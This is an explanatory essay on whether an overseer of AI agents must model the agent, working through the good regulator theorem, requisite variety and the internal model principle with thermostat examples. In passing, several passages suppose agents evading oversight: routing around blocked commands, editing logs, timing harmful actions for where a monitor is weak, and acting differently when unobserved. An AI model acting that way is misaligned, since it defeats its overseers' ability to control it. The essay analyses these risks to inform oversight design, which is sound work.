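# Must a reliable overseer contain a model of the system it oversees?

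## What an overseer is and what it might have to model

An overseer is any mechanism that watches an agent and can block, change or stop what the agent does. The agents here are AI systems, most built on large language models, that act over many steps. They run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money. The overseer may be a person with a stop button, a second language model that reads each command before it runs, or a few lines of code that refuse any payment above a limit. An overseer's monitor is the part that observes and raises an alarm or gives a verdict. A safety filter is an overseer that passes an agent's action if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe one.

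Many writers take two older results as proof that a reliable overseer must contain a model of the agent it watches. One is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). The other is the internal model principle, from the control theory of the 1970s. The 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but people still dispute whether it proves what its title asserts. Its use has spread to AI despite the dispute. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing the AI agents that companies deploy, cites the 1970 paper in arguing how to control them.

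If the claim holds for overseers, nobody can reliably oversee an agent too complex to model. That would be a serious problem, because people want overseers mainly for agents whose workings they do not understand. An overseer able to model such an agent might be about as complicated as the agent, and would then need an overseer itself. If the claim is false, or holds only for some kinds of overseer, a simple mechanism that people can inspect may be enough for some jobs.

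The claim is too vague to test as stated because it doesn't specify what the model represents, where the model is, or how well the overseer has to perform.

### A thermostat in a room

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots, has a vocabulary for these questions. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* gives the standard teaching example, a gas furnace heating a house while the air outside stays at 50°F. The thermostat's setting is 55°F overnight and jumps to 65°F at 6 a.m. The room is now too cold, so the thermostat opens the gas valve. The furnace delivers heat faster than the house loses it, and the temperature climbs slightly past 65°F. The thermostat then shuts the valve, the room cools to slightly below 65°F, the valve opens again, and the cycle repeats all day.

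The thermostat is the *regulator* (or controller), a system that acts on another to keep some quantity or state within a target. The *plant* is the system the regulator acts on, here the house and its furnace. The *exosystem* is the outside source of the disturbances or reference signals that the regulator must cancel or follow. Here it is the weather and the schedule that changes the setting at six o'clock; *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) adds sunshine and the body heat of the people at home. Neither the regulator nor the plant influences the exosystem; the furnace warms the house but does not change the weather. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) compares the exosystem to an orchestra, with regulator and plant as "an attentive but passive audience". *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) notes that Wonham elsewhere calls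 the exosystem a "convenient fiction", because it stands in for whatever disturbances the regulator has to compensate for.

The *state* of a system is the set of facts that, together with its inputs, fixes what happens next. For a crude picture of the room one number will do, the temperature T. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the inputs. In steps of ten minutes, a rough rule for the room is

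T′ = T + a·u − b·(T − V)

where T′ is the next temperature, V is the temperature outside, and u is 1 while the furnace burns and 0 while it is off. The number a is how many degrees the furnace adds in one step, and b is the share of the difference between indoors and outdoors that leaks away. Suppose a is 2 and b is 0.02. At 65°F inside and 50°F outside, the room loses 0.3 degrees per step with the furnace off and gains 1.7 with it on. At −35°F outside the loss reaches 2 degrees per step, which is all the furnace can supply, and on any colder day no thermostat could hold 65°F, however much it knew about the house. Having enough power to act is a separate requirement from having a model.

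*Feedback* is the loop between the two systems, in which the thermostat changes the temperature and the temperature changes what the thermostat does. A furnace on a timer has no such loop. Because of feedback, the thermostat can work with only a setting, a thermometer reading and a rule, perhaps "on below 64, off above 66". It doesn't store a or b, and it has no reading of V.

A thermostat depends on its thermometer. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed against the wall that held his thermostat. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, the heating shuts off, and his study gets cold. The same book passes on a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a reading below 300°. A supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. In both cases, the reading that was supposed to guide regulation no longer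 matched the temperature that mattered.

### The same diagram with an AI agent in it

An overseer takes the thermostat's place in the diagram, and the rest follows.

| Role | Heated house | Overseen agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Thermostat | Overseer |
| Plant | House and furnace | The AI agent, with the files, accounts and people it acts on |
| Exosystem | Weather, schedule of settings | Incoming tasks, prices, news: whatever the agent cannot affect |
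| State | Room temperature | The agent's memory and the condition of everything it acts on |
| Reading | Thermometer | Log of commands and messages, perhaps the agent's written reasoning |
| Action | Open or shut the valve | Pass, block, replace or shut down |

The fit is imperfect. An agent may try another route to the same end when the overseer refuses a command, while a house loses heat the same way after the thermostat shuts the valve. The agent is in effect a regulator too, with its own feedback loop running inside the overseer's. It may also be able to change the overseer's readings, for instance by editing the log. The exosystem is smaller than it first looks, because the agent influences any user who reads its answer before writing the next request, which makes that user part of the plant.

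The forum post *distilling the internal model principle* imagines a friendly AI overseeing a far more capable one, and instead treats the capable AI as the exosystem, the role the weather had earlier. The capable AI follows its own rule, and the overseer receives information about it but cannot influence it. This fits an overseer that only watches, but not one that blocks actions, because blocking is influence. The post also warns readers not to rely on the analogy. Still, a proof about regulators may require knowledge of the exosystem and much less of the plant, so moving the agent from one role to the other can change what the proof requires.

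### Agent, environment and outside signals

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's software is about to delete a folder. A model of the *agent* would describe how it chooses its actions. Such a model might predict the deletion before the agent proposed it, or reveal that the agent tends to delete things when tests fail. A model of the *environment* would describe the effects of the deletion, such as the loss of the only copy of the customer records. A model of the *outside signals* would describe what arrives from elsewhere, for example that a request to clear temporary files comes every night at two, but this one came at noon.

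These kinds of knowledge help in different cases. An overseer that knows about the customer records can stop the deletion without knowing why the agent attempted it. The same overseer might miss an agent that spreads the damage over forty harmless-looking steps, and some knowledge of the agent's habits could help it catch that.

An experiment on language models that grade text shows how easily the things an overseer might have to model can be confused. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) treats such a judge as a regulator and appeals to the 1970 theorem, among other results. In one example, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not answer the question. A judge that saw only this reply reported no error in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged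 the reply, because one of them gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. On one benchmark, access to the source raised the balanced accuracy of three judges from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795, where 0.5 is chance. The judges' scores were this close even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

The judges had lacked source material, which is part of the environment. They improved without learning anything about how the answering model worked. So the result supports a claim about what an overseer must be able to see, which is different from the claim that it must model the agent. Kumar and colleagues also report that most of the quantitative predictions they drew from the theory failed, so the support comes from their measurements rather than the theory.

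### The designer's model and the overseer's model

Whoever chose the furnace had to estimate something like a and b to make sure it could keep the house warm in January. According to the Pearson textbook, designing a controller takes a mathematical model of the plant in all but the simplest cases, though usually a simplified one. But the thermostat itself doesn't have to contain that model, and may store only two switching points.

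The textbook's cruise control example illustrates the difference with numbers. On a level road, each degree of throttle gives the car 10 mph. A controller with no speedometer has to divide the wanted speed by ten, so it sets 6.5 degrees for 65 mph. The ten is a fact about the car that the controller stores. If the engine wears until a degree gives only 9 mph, the car slows to 58.5 mph. A controller that reads the speedometer can instead set the throttle to ten times the gap between wanted and actual speed. The car then settles at about 64.4 mph with the good engine and 64.3 mph with the worn one. The engineer still needs a model to choose the multiplier, since too large a value can make a feedback loop unstable, but the running controller hardly depends on the car's exact response.

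Some thermostats fall in between. A heating system keeps giving off heat after the valve shuts, so a good thermostat switches off a little early. How early depends on the house, so the thermostat contains some information about the house. Whether this information counts as a model depends on the definition, and definitions vary widely. Ruffini counts even a plain on/off thermostat as carrying a very compressed model. Conant and Ashby allow that a model may have developed as the regulator improved, without anyone putting it there on purpose.

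The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to write outside one folder. The rule's author may have thought hard about what the agent might try, but when the rule runs it only compares a file path with a list. An overseer that forecasts the agent's next ten actions and steps in if the forecast looks bad does use a model while it runs. A designer's model also goes out of date. The Pearson textbook notes that plants drift, and AI agents change abruptly whenever a developer installs a new version. A rule that rests on facts about the folder may survive the change, but one that was safe only because of what its designer believed about the old version can then fail with no outward sign.

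### Some mathematics

A *function* assigns exactly one output to each input. The thermostat's simplest rule is a function from readings to valve positions. Many readings lead to the same position, so the position does not determine the reading.

A *structure-preserving map* is a function that translates the states of one system into states of another, such that stepping the first system and then translating gives the same result as translating and then stepping the second. The forum post's example is a robot that walks along the whole numbers, moving one place to the right at each step. If the function translates each position into "even" or "odd", a device that only alternates between those two states will always match the robot's translated position, but it won't record how far the robot has gone.

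*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of outcomes is. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and 2 when four are equally likely. Low entropy means the outcome is steady, whether or not it is good, so a room stuck at 40°F has the same entropy as one that stays at 65°F.

The *conditional probability* P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B has happened. It can differ greatly from P(B | A). Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor raises an alarm on 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Then P(alarm | harm) is 0.99, but P(harm | alarm) is only about 0.01, because there are about a hundred false alarms for every true one.

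### Four meanings of "reliable"

The strictest demand is *zero error*, or perfect regulation. The error, e = r − y, is the wanted value minus the measured one, and it must go to exactly zero and stay there. The on/off thermostat never achieves this because it works by letting the room temperature drift away from the setting and back. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online companion to a control textbook, explains that a controller whose push is proportional only to the present error does not force the error to zero either. Adding a term that accumulates past error provides a way to do so.

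*Error within a margin* is a weaker requirement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office that somebody wants to keep within 2°C of 20°C. A cheap thermostat is enough if the heater and cooler are strong enough. The paper adds that the goal belongs to the person who set it, not to the thermostat, and the same is true of the margins and limits in an overseer.

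A third standard is *never entering a forbidden state*. The householder may not care whether the room is at 63°F or 67°F as long as the pipes never freeze. Control engineers usually define safety this way. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) bases safety on sets of states that a system never leaves once it is inside. If such a set contains no forbidden states, a system inside it stays safe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) adds that a safety filter should aim to intervene only when the proposed action would put safety at risk. For an AI system, the standard could be that customer records never leave the company's servers.

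The last kind of reliability is a *bounded rate of failure*. Chin and colleagues mention equipment that must be within its operating conditions 95% of the time. For a monitor, the bound might be that it misses at most one harmful action in a thousand. Such a figure is a conditional probability that holds only for the mix of cases it is based on. An agent, unlike the weather, might save its harmful actions for the situations where the monitor is weakest, and then the miss rate from ordinary testing would be a poor guide to the rate in use.

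Whether a reliable overseer needs a model depends on which of these standards it must meet. Zero error is within any margin, and a system that stays within a margin avoids every forbidden state beyond it, but the reverse is not true in either case. Conant and Ashby list several tests of successful regulation, including keeping outcomes in a good set and keeping the average error small, and they choose low entropy for their proof. A proof that zero error requires some component would not apply to the on/off thermostat, which fails that standard every day but can still keep the room comfortable and the pipes from freezing.

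## The good regulator theorem and the law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) proved the law of requisite variety, a simpler result about regulators than the 1970 theorem. *Variety* is the number of distinct possibilities in a set, or the logarithm of that number. Under the law, a regulator with a given number of responses cannot reduce the variety of outcomes below a certain minimum.

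### Counting responses against disturbances

Ashby presents the law as a game. Player D, for disturbance, picks a row of a table. Player R, the regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. The entry where the row and column cross is the outcome. In the table below, D has four moves and R has two.

| D's move | Response α | Response β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |

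If R always answers α, all four outcomes occur and D alone decides the result. R does better by answering 1 and 3 with α, and 2 and 4 with β, which leaves only outcomes a and c. No strategy can reduce the outcomes to one, because each outcome appears at most once in each of the two columns and so can cover at most two of the four rows.

The law assumes that, as in this table, no column contains the same outcome twice, which means that no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. With r rows and c columns, each outcome then covers at most c rows, so at least r/c different outcomes remain. In logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses, here 2 − 1 = 1 bit. R cannot always reach this minimum. One of Ashby's tables has nine rows and three columns, so the minimum is three outcomes, but R's best strategy leaves five.

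The same law holds for entropies. Let D, R and E be the disturbance, the response and the outcome as random quantities, and let H(D | R) be the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains once the response is known. The condition on the columns becomes H(E | R) ≥ H(D | R), meaning that for a known response the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then

H(D) + H(R | D) = H(R) + H(D | R) ≤ H(R) + H(E | R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

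The first two expressions are equal because both are the joint entropy of D and R. The last step holds because H(R) + H(E | R) is the joint entropy of R and E, which never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies. Rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R | D)]

The bracketed term is the information that the response carries about the disturbance, and it is the most uncertainty a regulator can remove. For a given H(R), the lower bound on the remaining uncertainty is smallest when H(R | D) is zero, meaning that the disturbance fully determines the response. The law therefore requires the regulator's responses to depend on the disturbance, but it does not require the regulator to know where the disturbance came from or what will happen next.

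The law of requisite variety looks discouraging for an overseer, because an agent can issue millions of different commands and an overseer with two responses could at best halve the number of outcomes.

### A response that works whatever happens

Ashby added the condition on columns to exclude tables that make R's game too easy, but easy tables are common. In one of his exercises, a butler is waiting for an unknown dinner guest. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only two of these drinks to please any of the three guests, because sherry suits both Mr. A and Mr. C, and gin suits Mrs. B. If the only outcomes are "pleased" and "not pleased", the sherry column contains "pleased" twice, so the table doesn't meet the law's condition.

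Shutdown violates the condition completely. If the four-row table gains a third column, headed "stop", with the outcome s in every row, R can hold the outcome at s by always giving that response. The entropy proof also fails, because the outcome is certain once the response is "stop", however uncertain the disturbance is. In Ashby's version of the law for such tables, if an outcome can occur up to k times in a column, the floor drops by a further log k. In the stop column, k equals the number of rows, so log k cancels the whole variety of the disturbances and no floor remains.

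*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica website, describes this extra term as the effect of buffering. A tortoise's shell is a buffer in this sense because it turns all sorts of blows and bites into the same negligible disturbance. Ashby contrasts the tortoise with a fencer without armour, who has to watch the opponent closely and match each move.

Suppose an overseer can only pass a command or stop the agent, and that a stopped agent is an acceptable outcome. Every row of the table then contains an acceptable entry. The overseer never fails if it stops the agent whenever passing the command would do harm, which requires only one bit of response. An overseer that always stops the agent needs no information, but it also gets no work out of the agent. To let harmless work through, it needs one bit of information about each command, whether it is harmful or not, even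 if there are millions of different commands. That bit may be very hard to get right, and counting rows and columns does not measure how hard.

The argument also holds only if stopping is acceptable in every row. If the overseer stops an agent halfway through moving customer records between servers, some records may end up on neither server. Stopping is not acceptable in that row, so the overseer needs another response.

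### The theorem of 1970

The law limits how far a regulator can narrow the outcomes. Conant and Ashby went on to ask what the rule of the best regulator looks like. Their theorem uses these quantities:

- S is the state of the system, and it takes each value s with a fixed probability p(s).
- R is the regulator's action. In state s the regulator takes action r with probability p(r | s), and these probabilities are its whole description.
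- Z is the outcome. A fixed function ψ determines it from the action and the state, so z = ψ(r, s).
- A regulator is *optimal* if no other choice of p(r | s) gives a lower entropy H(Z).

This set-up has the regulator respond to the state itself. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that react to the cause of a disturbance from regulators that react to an error after it has appeared. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain raises heat production, but only after the blood has cooled. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby call control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and mainly consider the other kind, but they assert that the theorem covers feedback too. A reader commenting on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), a forum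 post that extends the result, objected that room thermostats, and all of control theory, fall outside the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities p(s) are fixed, or at most drift slowly. Conant and Ashby describe the system as the regulator's opponent, but its behavior does not change in response to what the regulator does. An AI agent that learns what its overseer blocks and tries something else does not fit this assumption.

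The main step in the proof is a lemma that if a regulator is optimal, all the actions it might take in a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in state s the regulator sometimes takes r₁, leading to z₁, and sometimes r₂, leading to a different outcome z₂. Let z₁ be at least as likely overall as z₂. If the regulator took r₁ slightly more often in state s and r₂ correspondingly less often, the probability of z₁ would rise by some small amount Δ, that of z₂ would fall by Δ, and no other outcome's probability would change. The entropy of the outcomes changes with Δ at the rate log₂[(p(z₂) − Δ)/(p(z₁) + Δ)], which is negative because the fraction is below 1. The change would therefore lower the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal.

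The theorem follows from the lemma. In some states an optimal regulator may still choose randomly between two actions, but both must lead to the same outcome, so always taking one of them leaves the entropy unchanged. Once this is done for every state, p(r | s) contains only ones and zeros, so the action is a function of the state, r = h(s). Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and they consider it a model of the system because its actions are the system's states mapped by h.

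### Three states and three actions

Take three equally likely states, with outcomes as follows.

| State | Action r₁ | Action r₂ | Action r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a | b | c |
| s₂ | b | a | a |
| s₃ | c | c | a |

A regulator that tosses a coin between r₁ and r₂ in state s₁, takes r₂ in s₂ and takes r₃ in s₃ produces outcome a with probability 1/6 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 5/6 and b with probability 1/6. The entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. The lemma rules out mixtures like the coin toss in s₁, because r₁ and r₂ lead to different outcomes there. If the regulator always takes r₁ in s₁, the outcome is always a and the entropy is zero.

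In state s₂ the regulator could toss a coin between r₂ and r₃ and still be optimal, because both lead to a, but its action would then not be a function of the state. Without the coin toss, two rules are possible. One uses r₁ in s₁, r₂ in s₂ and r₃ in s₃, so anyone who sees the action can tell the state. The other uses r₁ in s₁ and r₃ in both s₂ and s₃, so an observer who sees r₃ cannot tell whether the system is in s₂ or s₃. Both rules count equally as models under the theorem.

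### What the theorem establishes

Within this set-up, at least one optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. This does not justify the "every" in the paper's title, because the regulator that tosses a coin in s₂ is just as good. Conant and Ashby concede this after the proof, adding that optimal regulators which are not models are "all unnecessarily complex". By complexity they mean only randomness, so a deterministic regulator would count as simple however much unnecessary code it ran.

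The theorem also defines "model" too loosely. Suppose the three-state system had a fourth action that switched everything off, with the same outcome in every state. A regulator that always took this action would reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero, and its rule would be a constant function of the state, which the 1970 definition counts as a model. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes this point and concludes that it isn't sensible to call such a regulator a model. The definition would also count an overseer that shuts down every agent, whatever the agent does, as a model of all of them.

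Even when the function is not constant, it contains no dynamics. In the theorem, a state occurs, the regulator acts, and an outcome results, but no state leads to the next, so the function is not a structure-preserving map between two systems' transitions. A lookup table meets the definition of a model. Conant and Ashby knew that their conclusion depended on this definition, and they remark that one could assert almost anything and then "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They thought theirs was natural enough to deserve a theorem, and later writers have proposed other definitions.

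The good regulator theorem counts a regulator as optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. Low entropy means only that the outcome is steady, so an optimal regulator need not do anything useful. The theorem also covers only regulators that reach the exact minimum. The actions of a very good overseer that makes a few errors a year need not be a function of the system's state.

### Baez and Wentworth on the proof

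In a 2016 blog post, the mathematician John Baez reported getting stuck in the 1970 paper. He wrote that it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and does not clearly state the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion, so he guessed at its essential core and worked from that. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit Baez and the AI safety researcher John Wentworth with noticing that the theorem covers only some good regulators. The forum post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) is harsher about the paper's value and calls the main theorem "correct but trivial".

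Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls Conant and Ashby's claim "simply false" if "making a model" has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables or structure from some information about them. Their paper first describes a regulator that has to act on whatever information reaches it, but the proof uses a regulator that already has the state s. This is a different problem, and Conant and Ashby do not point out the change. A regulator that is given the state has nothing to reconstruct, and it would qualify as a model even if its action were just to return that state.

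The lemma and the entropy argument still hold, but these objections remove the reason for citing the theorem in debates about oversight, where the difficulty is usually that nobody can see the agent's full state.

### Wentworth's repair for partial knowledge

In the first of his two repairs, Wentworth lets the regulator see only an observation X, which may leave the state S uncertain. He also replaces low entropy with high expected utility, so that the regulator aims at good outcomes and not just steady ones. After observing x, it should choose the action r with the largest value of

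Σ P(s | x) · P(z | r, s) · u(z)

where the sum runs over all states s and outcomes z, and u(z) is the utility of outcome z. The observation enters this formula only through P(s | x), the probability of each state given what the regulator has seen. That set of probabilities is the *posterior distribution*. Two observations with the same posterior pose exactly the same problem, so a regulator without needless variation acts the same way after both. Its action is a function of the posterior.

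For example, suppose an agent asks to delete a folder, and the overseer does not know whether a backup exists. Passing the command is worth 1 if there is a backup and −20 if there is none, while blocking it is worth 0. If p is the probability of a backup, passing has an expected value of p − 20(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 20/21, or about 0.952. Suppose p is 0.99 when the log contains the line "backup finished", and 0.1 when it contains "backup failed" or neither line. The best overseer passes the command in the first case and blocks it in the other two.

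An overseer could calculate these probabilities and compare them with 20/21, or it could search the log for the words "backup finished" and pass the command only if it found them. Both methods would lead to the same action in every case. The theorem shows that the best regulator behaves like one that works out the posterior, without establishing how it works internally.

Wentworth did not know whether the result would still hold if the goal were again to minimise entropy. A regulator that maximises utility can solve the problem for each observation separately, but one that minimises entropy can't, because the outcome may be certain after each observation and still vary widely across observations. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* shows that the result does hold. If a regulator randomises between two actions after some observation, its overall outcome distribution is a mixture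 of the two it would get by always taking one action or the other. A mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, so at least one of the pure choices does better. The post also drops two assumptions of the 1970 proof, that only one outcome distribution achieves the minimum and that action and state fully determine the outcome. It too stresses that the result concerns behaviour and not structure.

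### The repair that forces a regulator to store a model

Wentworth's other repair does concern the regulator's internal structure. The regulator first sees X and stores something computed from it, which Wentworth calls M, then loses access to X. Later it learns Y, which determines its objective, or in Wentworth's description, which game it will play. It must choose its action from M and Y alone.

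Four conditions together make M a model:

- The regulator's decisions are optimal, in the sense of highest expected utility.
- Information arrives in separate parts, and the regulator has to keep the early part until it decides.
- Storage is costly, so M holds as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- The possible games are varied enough. Whenever two observations give different posteriors over the state, at least one value of Y calls for different actions after them.

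Under these conditions, M is the same for two observations exactly when their posteriors are the same. If the posteriors differ, some game requires different actions for the two observations. A regulator with the same M for both would act the same way in that game and be wrong in one case, so M has to differ. If the posteriors are equal, the best action is the same in every game. Storing different values of M would then waste space, so M has to be the same. M is therefore an encoding of the posterior distribution. The proof assumes a single optimal strategy for simplicity, but the conclusion holds without that assumption.

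The deletion example shows why a coarser summary is not enough. Suppose the overseer reads the logs in the morning, keeps a note and loses the logs. In the afternoon it learns c, the harm from losing the folder. Passing the command is worth p − c(1 − p), which is positive when p is above c/(1 + c). If c were known in the morning to be 20, the note could be one bit recording whether p is above 20/21. If c could be either 4 or 20, the note would have to show which of three ranges p falls in. But if c can be any positive number, no two values of p can share a note. For example, c = 12 separates p = 0.90 from p = 0.95, because passing the command is worth −0.30 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. The note must therefore specify p exactly, which gives the full distribution because there are only two states. With more states, and enough variety in the games, the note has to contain a probability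 for each state.

The conditions do not hold for a filter that checks each command against one fixed rule as it arrives, since it doesn't need to remember anything and its objective doesn't change. Nor do they hold for an overseer that keeps complete logs, since it can wait for the question and then work out the answer from the logs. They come closest to holding for an overseer that follows an agent for weeks, can keep only a summary, and later has to rule on requests that nobody foresaw. A team that watches an agent during a trial period and afterwards decides which permissions to give it is roughly in that situation. So is a general-purpose monitor that developers train before they know which rules its users will want to enforce. For such a monitor, the training data are X, the trained network is M, and the users' rules are Y. One reader of Wentworth's post concluded that neural networks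 trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build models of their environments, but real training guarantees neither optimal decisions nor minimal storage.

The later decisions determine what the summary has to describe. In the deletion example, it describes a backup, which is part of the agent's environment. It has to describe the agent only if some decision depends on a fact about the agent, such as whether the agent behaves differently when it expects nobody to check. Even then, the proof requires only probabilities for such facts, which is much less than a working copy of the agent.

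The proof also doesn't cover overseers that are slightly worse than optimal. Later theorems do, by bounding regret, the shortfall from the best achievable performance. The loss from using a rough summary depends on the stakes. Suppose the overseer rounds p to the nearest hundredth. When c is 12, rounding causes an expected loss of at most 0.025, a fortieth of the value of one safe deletion. When c is 1,000, an overseer that rounds 0.995 up to 1 will pass the command, with an expected loss of about 4.

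## The internal model principle for linear control systems

Unlike the good regulator theorem, the internal model principle applies to systems that run continuously under a persistent disturbance, and to regulators that bring the error to exactly zero. It is also more specific about what such a regulator contains, namely a copy of the exosystem's dynamics.

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved this for linear systems, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the states and inputs. They published a second paper on the principle in 1976. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2021) also credit E. J. Davison, who solved the same problem independently in the same years.

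### Removing a constant disturbance

Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm, so that the target is x = 0, and suppose

ẋ = −x + b·u + d

Here ẋ is the rate at which x changes, u is the control (heating if positive, cooling if negative), b is the strength of the control, and d is a disturbance such as the heat from an oven. The term −x is the room's tendency to drift back to the target on its own. Work on this theorem usually defines the error as the measured value minus the target, so the error here is x. This is the opposite of the sign used for the thermostat.

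With b = 1 and d = 1, the control u = −9x opposes the error in proportion to its size. This gives ẋ = −10x + 1, so the room settles at x = 0.1. It can't settle at x = 0, because the control would be zero there too and nothing would offset the oven's heat. A larger multiplier shrinks the error (u = −99x leaves 0.01), but no finite multiplier removes it. According to Wonham, engineers knew by the 1930s that error feedback alone needs high gain to make the error small.

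Now give the controller a state z that accumulates the error:

ż = x, u = −9x − 16z

The number 16 is the *integral gain*. Since z stops changing only when x is zero, the system can come to rest only at x = 0. It does settle there, with z at 1/16 and u at −1, which cancels the oven's effect.

This *integral action* is the simplest internal model. The exosystem for a constant disturbance follows the rule ḋ = 0, and once the error is zero, the integrator follows the same rule, ż = 0. The integrator can hold any constant value, and the accumulated error determines which one. If b is really 0.5, z settles at 1/8 and u at −2, and x still goes to zero even though the controller receives no information about the change in b.

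A single integrator cannot remove the error caused by a growing disturbance, d = t. The control has to fall steadily to cancel the disturbance, so z has to rise steadily, and z rises only while there is an error. With b = 1, the room settles at x = 1/16, which is 1 divided by the integral gain. Adding a second integrator, ẇ = z, removes this error.

Suppose instead that a sensor measures d, and the controller sets u = −d to cancel it. With b = 1, the error goes to zero. With b = 0.5, the control cancels only half the disturbance, and an error of 0.5 remains. The lasting errors compare as follows.

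| Control | d = 1, b = 1 | d = 1, b = 0.5 | d = t, b = 1 | d = t, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −9x | 0.1 | 0.18 | grows | grows |
| u = −9x − 16z | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| u = −9x − 16z − 8w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u = −d | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | grows |

### The theorem

Systems with many states need matrices. The notation below follows Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen's *The Structure of Robust Controllers for Distributed Parameter Systems*, with an additional term, Le, that lets the control also respond directly to the error.

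- Exosystem: v̇ = Sv
- Plant: ẋ = Ax + Bu + Ev
- Error: e = Cx + Du + Fv
- Controller: ż = G₁z + G₂e, u = Kz + Le

The room with a constant disturbance has v = d, S = 0, A = −1, B = b, E = C = 1 and D = F = 0. The integral controller has G₁ = 0, G₂ = 1, K = −16 and L = −9.

The *eigenvalues* of a matrix such as S describe the motions that a system makes without outside input. An eigenvalue with a negative real part belongs to a motion that dies out. The theorem has four conditions:

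- Everything is linear, and the exosystem's signals do not die out, which means that no eigenvalue of S has a negative real part.
- The loop is stable, so that with v set to zero the plant and controller return to rest from any starting state.
- The error goes to zero from every starting state of plant, controller and exosystem.
- Stability and zero error both survive small changes in the system's parameters.

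Francis and Wonham conclude that the controller must use feedback of the regulated variable, and that the feedback loop must contain a suitably duplicated model of the exosystem's dynamics.

The model specifies the kind of signal but not its size. In the lecture notes *Output regulation and internal model principle*, the exosystem for a sine wave fixes the frequency but not the amplitude or phase.

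"Duplicated" means that a controller with p regulated quantities needs p copies of the internal model. Suppose one constant disturbance affects both the temperature and the humidity of a room. A single integrator can drive the heater and the humidifier only in one fixed proportion. The proportion that cancels the disturbance depends on the plant, so an error would remain after almost any small change in the plant. With two integrators, the controller can drive the heater and the humidifier in any proportion.

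*Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (Paunonen, 2015) proves the modern form of the theorem for a wide class of systems that includes heat spreading through a plate. When the loop is stable and the number of regulated quantities is finite, a controller achieves robust regulation if and only if it contains the p copies. Fewer copies can be enough when the controller has to withstand only a limited class of changes chosen in advance.

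Robustness in this sense can cover large changes as well as small ones. Laakkonen's *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) defines a robust controller as one that regulates every plant it stabilises.

### Why the controller must contain the copy

Once the error is zero, a controller driven by the error receives no input, yet the disturbance continues. The controller must therefore generate the control that holds the error at zero even with no input, a condition that *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) expresses as an equation. In the room example, this control is u = −d/b at every moment. For a constant d, the controller needs a state that can hold any constant. For d = t, it needs states that produce steady growth without input, and for a sine wave, it needs a pair of states that oscillate at the wave's frequency.

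Transfer functions allow a precise proof. The *Laplace transform* turns a function of time into a function of a variable s, and for a system that starts from rest it turns "rate of change" into multiplication by s. The constant 1 becomes 1/s, t becomes 1/s², and sin ωt becomes ω/(s² + ω²). A signal dies out if every root of its transform's denominator has a negative real part. Otherwise it persists or grows. A *transfer function* is the ratio of a system's transformed output to its transformed input. For the room it is b/(s + 1).

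The lecture notes *Characteristics of Feedback Control Systems IV* give the argument for a single loop. The plant is nP/dP and the controller is nC/dC, where nP, dP, nC and dC are polynomials in s. The disturbance reaches the output through nQ/dP. The reference is nR/m and the disturbance is nD/m. The exosystem fixes m, while nR and nD depend on the signals' size and initial conditions.

1. Combining the equations around the loop gives the error, up to sign, as (dP·dC/dcl)·(nR/m) − (nQ·dC/dcl)·(nD/m), where dcl = dP·dC + nP·nC.
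2. Loop stability means that every root of dcl has a negative real part, so those roots contribute only terms that die out. The roots of m contribute terms that persist or grow.
3. The error therefore goes to zero only if the numerators cancel m. Since nR and nD can be anything, m must divide dP·dC for references and nQ·dC for disturbances.
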